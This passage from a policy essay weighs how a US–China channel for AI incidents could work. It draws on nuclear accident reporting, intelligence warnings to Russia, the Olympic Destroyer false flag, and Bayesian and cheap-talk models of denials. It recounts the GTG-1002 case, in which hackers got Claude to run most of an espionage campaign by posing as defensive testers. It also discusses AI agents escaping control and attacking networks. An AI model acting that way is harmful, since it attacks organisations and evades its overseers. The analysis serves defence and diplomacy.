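Russia's record is worse. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. Wind patterns suggested it came from the southern Urals, where the Mayak plant reprocesses used fuel, and a large study in 2019 reached the same conclusion. Russia denied that an accident had happened. The levels measured in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so it could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

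In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea killed at least five people. American officials believed the accident involved a nuclear-powered missile. The Russian government changed its explanation, and several Russian stations in the international network that detects nuclear tests stopped sending data.

Three cases are too few to measure compliance, but governments seem more willing to report civilian disasters that everyone can see than smaller or military ones they might hide. The convention is probably more useful for improving the content and speed of reports than for forcing reluctant governments to make them. In 1986, radiation readings in Sweden did more to end the Soviet silence about Chernobyl than a legal duty to report could have done.

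### What an AI alert could borrow

The September 2026 texts on the AI incident channel omit much of what the convention specifies. Requiring each government to keep a contact point open at all hours would settle the first question about staff. The convention's trigger is also well chosen, because it depends on possible harm to another country, not on who was at fault. A government can report an "assumed" cause and correct it later. Under such a rule, OpenAI's wish to understand the Medicare breach before reporting it would not have justified waiting.

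The threshold would be harder to copy. "Radiological safety significance" is vague, but officials can at least measure radiation and compare it with medical limits. The harm an AI agent might do inside another country's network has no equivalent unit, so Washington and Beijing would need a list of examples, such as any unauthorised entry into the computer systems of a hospital, a power grid or the military.

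Exempting weapons would matter more in an AI warning agreement than it does in a nuclear accident one. A channel that left out military systems would not cover a malfunctioning drone that could start a war. The United States and the Soviet Union covered nuclear weapons accidents in their 1971 agreement, and the proposed US–China memorandum on military crisis communication could cover drones.

AI incidents are also harder to trace from abroad than nuclear accidents. Swedish scientists could infer from radioactive particles and the wind direction that a Soviet reactor had failed. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. A government that expects its involvement to stay secret has less reason to admit it.

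### American warnings to Moscow

American intelligence agencies that learn of a credible and specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people have a "duty to warn" the intended victims or those responsible for protecting them. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, made this duty a formal directive in July 2015. FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) notes that the directive covers foreigners as well as Americans. Agencies can waive the duty, for example when a warning would endanger a source.

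In December 2017, the CIA warned Russia that Islamic State supporters planned to attack St Petersburg, with the Kazan Cathedral reportedly among the targets (Bach (2017), in *Putin Thanked Trump for a CIA Tip*). Russia's security service, the FSB, detained seven suspects a day before the planned attack. President Vladimir Putin called Trump to thank him, and the Kremlin said the information had been "enough to locate and detain the criminals", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *CIA Helped Russia Foil Terror Plot, Kremlin Thanks Trump* (2017). The Kremlin also promised to warn the United States of any threats against it, according to MPR News' *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings* (2017).

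Two years later, Russia detained two men suspected of planning attacks on New Year festivities in the same city, again after an American tip. SBS's *Vladimir Putin thanks Donald Trump for tip* reports that Putin again called Trump to thank him. Relations were poor in both years, and the United States had sanctions on Russia over Ukraine. But Putin lost nothing by accepting the help, and his security service could present the arrests as its own success.

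On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow publicly warned Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for the next 48 hours because extremists had imminent plans to attack. Washington also warned the Russian authorities privately. Putin dismissed the Western warnings as provocations on 19 March (Newsday, 2024). *White House Reveals Urgency of Warning Russians of Potential Terror Attack* (Komadovsky, 2024) reports that the Kremlin also called them blackmail. On 22 March gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue outside Moscow and killed at least 139 people. Islamic State claimed responsibility.

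### Why a true warning was not believed

The war in Ukraine is the most obvious reason. By 2024 the United States was arming Ukraine, and the embassy issued its alert eight days before voting began in Russia's presidential election. The Kremlin could easily see a public warning about crowds as an attempt to frighten voters.

The warning may also have seemed to expire, because it covered only 48 hours and the attackers struck 15 days after the embassy's alert. To an official who already distrusted the Americans, two weeks without an attack would have looked like proof that the threat was invented.

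Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said the American information had been too general to act on. However, SOFX (2024), a military news site, relays a Washington Post report that the private warning named Crocus City Hall. The name would have been enough to post more guards there, but it would not have identified the attackers, so the 2024 warning may still have been less useful for making arrests than the one in 2017.

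Russia's security services may have taken the American warning seriously at first, despite Putin's public contempt for it. On the day of the embassy's alert, the FSB said it had broken up an Islamic State cell that was planning to attack a Moscow synagogue. Russian officers may then have relaxed, or thought they had already stopped the plot. Even so, a leader who calls a warning a provocation makes it harder for his subordinates to keep acting on it.

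The Americans also received suspicion instead of thanks for their warning. Senior Russian officials alleged that Ukraine and Western countries were involved in the attack, and PolitiFact (2024) refuted a social media claim that the embassy's alert proved American guilt. A government that warned Beijing of an AI attack by a criminal group would risk the same suspicion, because the warning would show that it knew something about the attackers.

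In the break-even formula, the Crocus warning corresponds to a call that is answered but has no effect. Better equipment would not have helped, but evidence that the recipient could check for itself might have. An AI alert could make such checks easier than a terrorism warning does. An American official could send Beijing the network addresses an agent is using or a fingerprint of its files, and Chinese engineers could search for them at once without having to trust American motives. An alert should also explain what would show that the danger has passed, so that two weeks without an incident do not discredit it.

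### The Nunn–Lugar programme

As the Soviet Union collapsed, Moscow could no longer properly pay to secure its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and Washington feared that some would be stolen or sold. Neither side could solve this problem alone. In 1991 two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy the weapons.

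The programme grew over two decades and helped to deactivate more than 7,000 nuclear warheads. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. In 2002 an American-funded team destroyed anthrax buried on the Aral Sea island from which the Aralsk smallpox may have come.

Nunn–Lugar required much more openness than a warning does. American contractors visited military sites, and American auditors checked how Russia used the equipment, although Moscow kept both groups out of its most sensitive weapons plants. Russia accepted this when it was poor and its relations with the United States were fairly good. It let the original agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security in 2014. China is not short of money and has no comparable reason to admit American inspectors, so the programme is a poor model for AI.

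### The four cases compared

| Case | Threat | Secrecy surrendered | Intermediary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | A natural disease with visible symptoms | Almost none | WHO | Eradication, despite a secret Soviet weapons programme |
| Chernobyl and the 1986 convention | An accident in one country that harms others | Details of the accident; weapons exempt | IAEA, though states can also notify directly | Silence in 1986; uneven reporting since |
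| Terrorism warnings | An attack by a third party | Some intelligence, but not its source | None | Arrests in 2017 and 2019; failure in 2024 |
| Nunn–Lugar | Theft or sale of weapons | Access to many military sites | None | Thousands of warheads deactivated; Russia later withdrew |

Which row of the table an AI alert resembles depends on the incident. A warning that criminals have stolen a model is like a terrorism warning, because the sender is offering help and has nothing to admit. A warning that an American company's agent has entered a Chinese network is like a report about Chernobyl, because the sender must admit that something under its jurisdiction has gone wrong. Governments find the second kind harder to send, but it may be easier to believe, since a government gains little by falsely accusing its own companies. It might still admit to an accident in order to hide a deliberate attack.

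The first kind would therefore be a good way to start using the incident channel. A tip that helps Chinese police arrest someone would not embarrass anyone in Washington, and it would give Chinese officials a reason to read the next message. The goodwill might not last through a crisis over Taiwan, since Putin gave thanks for a warning in 2017 but still did not trust the one he received in 2024.

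No counterpart to WHO or the IAEA for AI incidents includes both the United States and China. If an escaped AI agent also threatened Australia, Washington or Beijing would have to choose to warn Canberra.

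## Incidents caused or faked by third parties

Someone outside both governments may cause an AI incident, or an attacker may leave clues that point to the wrong country. Either could lead to catalytic escalation, in which a third party's act draws two powers into conflict with each other.

### From Herman Kahn to AI

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn included "catalytic war" among the ways a nuclear war might begin. In a catalytic war, a third country deliberately starts a war between the two major powers for its own reasons. Kobe (1962) devoted an article, *A theory of catalytic war*, to the idea.

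Cold War strategists mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would provoke a war between the superpowers by secretly attacking one of them, although many thought this unworkable. The attacker would have needed a bomb, a way to deliver it anonymously, and confidence that neither superpower would discover the truth before destroying the other.

James Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that the scheme has become more plausible because the plotter no longer needs a bomb and can instead try to deceive the people and machines that decide when to use one. A shorter version of his argument, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, begins with a website's false report in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's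 defence minister replied on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

Johnson also invents several scenarios. In one, someone floods social media with false satellite images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move, and its rival strikes first. In another, hackers feed a rival's AI-assisted intelligence system a fake video of generals plotting an attack. An attacker might also hit two rivals at once and convince each that the other was responsible, which Johnson calls a "double-sided" attack.

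All these scenarios require a government to start a war on unconfirmed evidence. The United States and China have their own satellites and would not have to rely on pictures from social media. Johnson accepts that the accused country might be able to reassure its rival through diplomats. His argument is more convincing for smaller steps, such as raising an alert level or hacking back, which leaders may take on thinner evidence. China-US Focus, a commentary site based in Hong Kong, warns that when trust is low, officials may decide within hours that an unverified video is the other government's work.

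### Provocation, accident and disguise

Third parties can cause trouble between the United States and China in three ways. They can provoke a conflict on purpose, as in Johnson's scenarios. They can lose control of an AI system that then does damage in one or both countries. Or they can carry out an attack for their own reasons and disguise it as American or Chinese (a false flag). They may only want to escape blame, but the disguise can still start a conflict.

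An accident can look like a state attack, though it should be the easiest of these incidents to sort out because nobody is trying to deceive the investigators. Elmgren and Koh want their channel to cover one kind of accident, in which a compromised AI system attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. Suppose a Brazilian company builds an agent on an open Chinese model, runs it on rented American servers and loses control of it. Chinese investigators would trace the intrusions to the United States, while American investigators would recognise a Chinese model. The US government could get the customer's name from the server company, and the Chinese developer could say whether the model's behaviour was normal. With a channel for sharing this information, the two governments could solve the case in a day or two.

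Provocations and false flags are harder, because the attacker has planned for an investigation. The accused government may also be unsure of its own innocence. Chinese security agencies use private contractors for some of their hacking, so a diplomat in Beijing could sincerely deny an attack that a contractor carried out.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, a computer worm that researchers called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Wi-Fi and display screens failed, and visitors could not print their tickets. The worm also disabled the gates and lifts at a nearby ski resort. It stole passwords from each computer, used them to spread to others, and spent an hour wiping files on shared drives before disabling the computer.

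Security companies soon found clues that pointed to different attackers. On 12 February the Israeli company Intezer Labs reported links to Chinese hacking groups. Cisco Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer?* explains that 18.5% of the worm's code matched a password-stealing tool used by one of these groups. However, the group had based its tool on Mimikatz, a free program anyone can download. Other features resembled NotPetya, a destructive worm that Britain blamed on Russia that same month. Microsoft said Olympic Destroyer seemed to use a known method of attacking Windows, but withdrew the claim a few days later.

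The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group widely linked to North Korea. Most programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a Rich header, a hidden list of the tools and components used to build them, so two programs with identical headers probably have the same developers. According to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, the header in the worm's file-wiping component perfectly matched known Lazarus malware and matched nothing else in the company's collection.

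Kaspersky, a Russian security company, noticed the match on 13 February and thought it "too good to be true". Its researchers compared the header with the program. The header described a program made with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it began with startup code that only the 2010 version produces. Kaspersky concluded that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file. The attackers had also mistakenly left the genuine header in a faster version of the worm, which they compiled, apparently in a hurry, less than two hours after the worm hit the hotels.

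| Date | Days after the attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2018 | 3 | Intezer Labs reports links to Chinese groups |
| 13 February | 4 | Kaspersky finds the Lazarus match and doubts it |
| 14 February | 5 | Recorded Future suggests in public that the clues may be a false flag |
| 25 February | 16 | News that unnamed US officials blame Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, has spread |
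| 8 March | 27 | Kaspersky publishes its proof of the forgery |
| 19 October 2020 | 983 | The American and British governments formally blame the GRU |

Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) based its early suspicion on the odd mix of code from unrelated groups. The unnamed officials quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) added that the GRU had used North Korean internet addresses as cover. Kaspersky's researchers dismissed such anonymous claims as unverifiable and did not name a culprit.

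The formal accusations came more than two and a half years later. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment whose allegations no court has tested. Prosecutors say the officers created malware faked to look North Korean and hid the route between their servers and the victims (Fry and Rebo, 2020, *Summary*). The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says the GRU unit posed as both Chinese and North Korean hackers, and puts the probability that the unit was responsible at 95% or more.

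So at least one state has probably already tried to disguise an attack as China's work. It did little diplomatic damage because the target was a sports event and nobody was preparing to retaliate against Beijing. During a confrontation over Taiwan, the same timeline would have given Washington a Chinese suspect on the third day and public proof of a forgery on the twenty-seventh. But doubts arose much sooner than the proof, and a channel could convey such doubts. If Chinese analysts had told their American counterparts on the fourth day which clue looked wrong and how to test it, the Americans could have examined the file themselves.

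### GTG-1002

In the Olympic case, private researchers established that the clues were forged and governments named the culprit. When an attack uses a commercial AI model, one company may do both. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it called GTG-1002, after noticing suspicious activity in mid-September. The hackers had got Anthropic's Claude model to help by claiming to work for a security firm doing defensive tests. They used it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

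Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and Beijing rejected the accusation. The public report did not explain what connected the accounts to the Chinese government, and outside researchers complained that it left out the technical traces they would need to check the claim. Anthropic may well have been right, since it could see the hackers' instructions to Claude, which is better evidence than most victims get. But readers in Beijing or Washington could not test its conclusion without access to Anthropic's records.

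The case also shows how an attacker could frame another country. A group trying to implicate China could open accounts through Chinese internet addresses, write its instructions in Chinese and work during Beijing office hours. An AI company would have to look for slips like the unaltered header of 2018, and it might not find any. Anthropic also published its findings about two months after detecting the campaign, although it says it needed only ten days to investigate the campaign's extent. Governments in a dispute would want an answer much sooner.

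### Why a bare denial changes little

Suppose American officials think there is a 60% chance that China carried out an attack. They ask Beijing, which denies it. An innocent government would certainly deny the attack, and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of guilt:

**0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 1) = 0.57 / 0.97 ≈ 59%**

The denial moved the estimate by about one percentage point. Suppose it also comes with logs from the computers involved, which an innocent government would always supply and a guilty one could fake convincingly only 20% of the time. The estimate then falls to 0.12 / 0.52, or about 23%. If a government retaliates whenever it thinks guilt is more likely than not, it would retaliate after the denial alone but hold back after seeing the logs.

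| Beijing's reply | Chance of this reply if guilty | Chance if innocent | Estimate of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | 95% | 100% | 59% |
| Denial with logs that are hard to fake | 20% | 100% | 23% |
| Denial with logs that are easier to fake | 60% | 100% | 47% |
| Logs, when secrecy stops an innocent government from sending them half the time | 20% | 50% | 38% |
| No logs, under the same secrecy | 80% | 50% | 71% |

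The last row shows a danger in asking for evidence. Once Americans expect logs, an innocent government that withholds them to protect its secrets looks guiltier than it did before anyone asked. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which records they will never have to provide, so that withholding those records isn't treated as a sign of guilt.

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it has no direct consequences for the sender and nobody can verify it. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, one person knows something and sends a message to another, who decides what to do. The message becomes vaguer as the two people's interests diverge, and eventually conveys nothing.

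Their simplest example can be applied to an incident report. An incident's seriousness is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants its response to match the seriousness, but the sender always wants a response 0.1 lower. The sender can then credibly say only whether the incident is above or below 0.7. The receiver responds to "below" with 0.35 and to "above" with 0.85, the middle of each range. A sender whose incident is exactly 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie, and neither does a sender whose incident is above or below 0.7. If the gap between the responses the two governments want grows from 0.1 to 0.25, no message is credible.

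The model suggests that a government reporting its own accident could plausibly distinguish a minor incident from a grave one, but that finer distinctions would mean little without evidence. A denial of responsibility is even less credible, because guilty and innocent governments alike will deny responsibility to avoid retaliation.

Denials sometimes work. Israel's denial worked in 2016 because the false report was of an Israeli threat, and a government that wants to threaten someone gains nothing by disowning the threat. Reassurance can also work when the receiver can check it, as Soviet ships watching the American fleet could during the USS *Liberty* exchange in 1967. But in the break-even calculation, a bare denial on an AI channel would have an effectiveness close to zero in a dispute over who was responsible, however quickly someone answered.

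### The cybercrime hotline

Washington and Beijing have already built a channel for disputes about computer attacks. In September 2015, when American officials were considering sanctions over Chinese hacking, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly support such theft. Each promised to respond promptly to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity coming from its own territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review progress, and officials could use a hotline to escalate requests that ran into trouble. The hotline was therefore mainly for complaints about slow or unsatisfactory police work, though its managers later spoke of using it for urgent incidents too.

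Hackers stole the records of about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which handled security clearances, and the director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect. After the first ministerial meeting, in December 2015, Xinhua reported that an investigation had found the theft to be a criminal case and not a state-sponsored attack. Beijing did not name the criminals or publish any evidence. The explanation may have been true, but Beijing could have offered it even if it were false, so it gave Americans who suspected the Chinese state little reason to change their minds.

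The hotline opened in 2016. The first Trump administration replaced the ministerial meetings with a dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. It met only once, in October 2017, when the two governments promised to keep using the hotline. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the 2015 promise on commercial theft. Neither government has publicly described a serious incident that the hotline helped to resolve. It may have carried useful requests about ordinary criminals, which would rarely make the news.

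The wider agreement had a better reputation for a while. The American security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and partly credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. Even less of the decline can be attributed to the hotline, because most of it happened before the hotline existed.

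One weakness was the choice of agencies. The US Justice Department and Department of Homeland Security led for Washington, and the police ministry led for Beijing. The agreement did not list the Chinese armed forces as a participant, although in 2014 Washington had indicted five of their officers for hacking. Chinese police could investigate a criminal gang but could hardly investigate their own country's army on behalf of the United States. An AI channel would have the same problem if a military unit had built the agent under investigation.

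Its request procedure is still worth copying. A government that asks for a particular server's records from a particular day can check the answer, which it can't do if it asks, "Did you do this?" Requests also help when an outsider has routed an attack through Chinese or American computers, because the host government can seize the machine and look for whoever controlled it.

### The evidence and its price

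Different kinds of evidence answer different questions, and the most persuasive ones tend to cost the sender most.

| Evidence | What it could show | What sending it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses, times and file fingerprints | That both governments are looking at the same attack | What the sender has managed to detect |
| Customer records from an AI or server company | Who paid for the agent or the machine | Private data and the company's methods of catching misuse |
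| An agent's full logs, including its instructions | Whether a person ordered the attack or the agent malfunctioned | How the developer trains, tests and supervises its models |
| An analysis of forged clues | That someone tried to frame one of the two countries | The mistakes a forger should avoid next time |
| Intercepted messages or an informant's report | That a particular government gave the order | The source itself |

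The evidence in the first row would be enough for the opening alert, and the evidence in the next three rows should follow in the days after. Explaining how a forgery was detected can also help future attackers. Kaspersky's public explanation of the Rich header showed them that they need to make the header match the program. Sharing such an analysis through a private channel would reveal it to only one rival, but that rival may be the one most able to use it.

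Logs are useful only if the receiver believes that nobody rewrote them after the attack. Developers could compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs and give it to an outside body before anything went wrong. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but changing even one entry would produce a different fingerprint. If an American laboratory later sent Beijing the logs for 11 July, Chinese engineers could confirm that they were the same ones it had recorded that day. This would make it very hard to forge logs afterwards, which would lower the 20% in the calculation. A developer could still record false entries or leave some machines out.

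That limit matters most for denials. Complete and honest logs can show that an agent belonged to an American company and that nobody told it to attack, so they strongly support an admission, but they cannot show that the United States had no other agents running elsewhere. The 23% figure therefore applies best when the accused country's computers can be shown to have taken part, for example because a third party had hijacked a server in Shanghai. If the attack never touched China, Beijing would have no logs to send, even if it was innocent.

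A government in that position could offer to let the other side's experts question its engineers, or share what it knows about the real attacker. Cisco Talos points out that organisations with intelligence from intercepts or human sources may be the least willing to share it, because that could reveal how they got it. American officials were blaming the GRU within 16 days of the Olympic attack, but prosecutors did not set out a detailed case for another 32 months. If the victim had been Chinese and the forged clues had pointed to an American agency, the best proof of innocence might have been an intercepted Russian conversation, and Washington would have had to choose between convincing Beijing and protecting its source.

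## What keeping a channel open costs

A channel costs little to run, which is usually what advocates mean when they call it cheap. The other things a government gives up are harder to see, because they include things like a sanction that officials postpone or a weakness that an incident report reveals. An intelligence source is among the most valuable things a government could give up for a channel.

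### Staff, equipment and meetings

Neither government has published a budget for the incident channel, so the figures here are rough estimates. A desk staffed around the clock must cover 168 hours a week, so with leave and training each seat needs about five people. Two seats, one for a technical officer and one for an interpreter, need ten people. If each person costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the desk costs $2.5 million a year. Two trips a year for a delegation of 20, at $10,000 a person, add $400,000. Secure equipment and exercises might bring the total to $5 million, a quarter of the $20 million assumed in the break-even calculation.

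This sum would be a tiny share of the US government's budget, but between a third and a half of CAISI's. CAISI's British counterpart has a much larger budget and could pay the same amount more easily.

Keeping a channel open takes senior officials' time, which is scarcer than money. Bessent runs the Treasury, negotiates with China over trade and leads the AI dialogue, so he has little time to settle what counts as an incident. CAISI's specialists have a similar problem because the people best able to interpret an alert also test new models.

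A channel also gives away information. Technical contact can leak knowledge that strengthens a rival's models, and even a plain alert reveals what the sender has detected.

False reassurance, like the one the head of China CDC gave his American counterpart in January 2020, could cost more than any of this. Suppose nine answered calls in ten cut the danger of a crisis by 20%, but the tenth doubles it because the recipient relaxes too soon. Answered calls then cut the danger by an average of 0.9 × 20% − 0.1 × 100%, or 8%. On the base figures, the channel's yearly benefit falls from $600 million to $240 million. That $360 million loss is 18 times the assumed running cost, without counting any extra risks a government takes because it feels protected.

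### Sanctions delayed in 2023

The best-documented case of American restraint came after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon* (Martina, 2023) is a Reuters report based on four sources and internal emails. Two days after the shoot-down, Rick Waters, who ran the State Department's China office, told staff to "push non-balloon actions to the right", meaning to postpone them. He expected to return to them in a few weeks, but many were still on hold in May.

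One delayed measure was a rule, drafted by the Commerce Department, to revoke export licences for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, including those for less sensitive technology. The defence and energy departments were ready to support it in late February, but Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, was not, because her department was trying to revive Blinken's postponed trip to Beijing. The State Department also delayed sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It had already put these off in October 2022, and again in mid-January because Blinken's visit was near, so the balloon was not the original reason for the delay.

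A Chinese official told Reuters that a visit would be more likely if Washington dropped the balloon affair, and that China did not want the FBI to publish its findings.

The State Department replied that it had helped impose a record number of sanctions and export controls, and that the order of such measures mattered. One official denied that Sherman had called the Commerce Department to delay action on Huawei. A week later, McCaul (2023), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the department in a letter of refusing to use tools Congress had provided. He said the report was consistent with information his committee had received but did not describe that information, so his letter adds little independent evidence.

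The delays probably helped Blinken reach Beijing in June 2023, but they were not a concession made to get talks on AI, which the two presidents did not agree to hold until that November. Blinken's trip may have made that agreement easier, so a critic could fairly count a small part of the delay as a concession for the later AI talks.

### Chip limits before Shenzhen

American rules have long restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. Officials also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of helping divert Nvidia chips to China. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent pushed for tighter limits for months. The process slowed because Trump was courting Xi and advisers opposed a commercial fight with Beijing.

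It is less clear that Trump himself put off the limits. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action three times. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* dates the approvals to May, August and 5 November, and says that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, resisted and warned of a trade war. But Trump later accepted the reason for the delay, saying that without the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed "you could have a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*.

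The Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November, hours before Trump left for Asia. Chip suppliers will need a licence to sell to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that it exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

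In Republic World's *US Tightens AI Chip Export Rules Ahead Of Trump-Xi Meeting*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire called the new US rule the "first good-faith effort" in a year and a half to close loopholes. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* judges that the administration also designed the rule to avoid antagonising Beijing too much. A scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive strongly influenced the timing.

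Beijing protested that the rule broke understandings between the two countries, but Xi still met Trump three days later. On 24 November China extended its pause on restricting exports of some critical minerals to the United States. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce while holding on to a "re-escalation switch", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

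This suggests that some of the earlier caution was unnecessary, but does not prove it, because Trump had meanwhile backed the return of Huang, who favours selling chips to China, and Beijing may be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. The rule may also have delayed the opening of the incident channel.

### Restraint for trade or for AI talks?

American restraint towards China's technology companies began well before the AI talks resumed.

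| Period | What Washington held back | Reported reason | AI talks at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 – May 2023 | Uyghur sanctions; Huawei rule | Blinken's visit | None |
| Mid-2025 | New export controls | Trade talks and a meeting with Xi | None |
| Early 2026 | Limits on Chinese telecoms companies and data-centre equipment | Trade truce | None |
| October 2025 – June 2026 | Blacklisting of more than 100 companies | Fear of escalation | Agreed in May |
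| September 2026 | New tariffs | Unclear; perhaps to keep them as leverage | First meeting that month |
| May – November 2026 | Action against Megaspeed | Fear of a trade war | Under way |

*Tech curbs?* (Singh, 2025) relays the Financial Times' account of the 2025 freeze. *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit* (Alper, 2026) links the next round to the October 2025 truce, in which China agreed to delay restrictions on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers badly need. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Alper that China's power to cut off these minerals "ties the president's hands".

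The Entity List is a US blacklist of foreign companies that American firms cannot supply without a licence. An interagency committee had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had added no one since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The gap began seven months before Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks. The Business Times' *US said to hold off on tariffs until after Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that the reason for September's tariff delay is uncertain.

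None of these reports cites the AI talks as the reason for holding back. In November Trump was mainly seeking an economic agreement before the truce expired in January, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*. Bessent leads the AI dialogue and would have had the strongest motive to protect it, yet he was the one pressing for tighter chip limits. After Shenzhen he told CNBC that remote access to chips "has been curtailed", Mint reported.

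The AI dialogue may still have benefited from restraint meant to protect a summit. China listed eight agreements from the September summit, and AI was part of one. Dividing the restraint before the summit equally among the agreements would attribute an eighth of it to AI. That share is probably too high, because Washington showed similar restraint when it had no AI talks to protect.

### A bargain or an exchange of warnings

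Critics worry less about the chip limits of 2026 than about a habit of giving China concessions in return for high-level talks. Martina's sources said that earlier engagement had followed this pattern and that the talks had achieved little. Former Biden officials say that at the 2024 Geneva talks, the Chinese tied progress on AI safety to the lifting of chip controls.

Greer, the US trade representative, attended the September 2026 AI talks in New York and said nobody brought up export controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks China has grown more confident in its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Beijing may be asking for less in return for dialogue because it needs American chips less, and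 it could ask for more again if new controls hurt. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expects China to answer any new controls with wider restrictions on rare earths.

McGuire would use the talks to seek agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would leave export controls out, and argues that tightening them need not prevent cooperation on safety.

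MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this treats the dialogue as arms control. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government adopts a safety measure because it finds it useful, whatever the other does. They think Biden and Xi each already favoured the policy in the 2024 nuclear statement and negotiated only when and how to announce it. They also reject trades such as allowing China better chips in return for limits on its open-source models. Similarly, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reads Bessent's support for the November rule as a signal that cooperation on AI risks will not weaken chip limits.

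MacCarthy and Schonander have the better argument about an incident channel. A warning that an AI agent has escaped helps both countries even if neither limits its models. McGuire's proposal addresses a different danger, that companies will build systems that can't be contained even with a warning, and exchanging good practices might do little about that. But limits on AI development would require both countries to give up much more than a channel would, and neither could easily check the other's compliance. If officials negotiated limits and warnings together, failure to agree on limits could also delay an agreement on warnings.

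Even when chips are kept off the AI agenda, Beijing can respond to a chip rule by restricting mineral exports. American officials who expect this may hold back on chip rules without anyone mentioning AI.

### What Beijing would give up

Keeping a channel open would have drawbacks for China as well. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard, told the Los Angeles Times that she doubted China wanted a discussion that drew attention to its spying or put its supply networks at risk.

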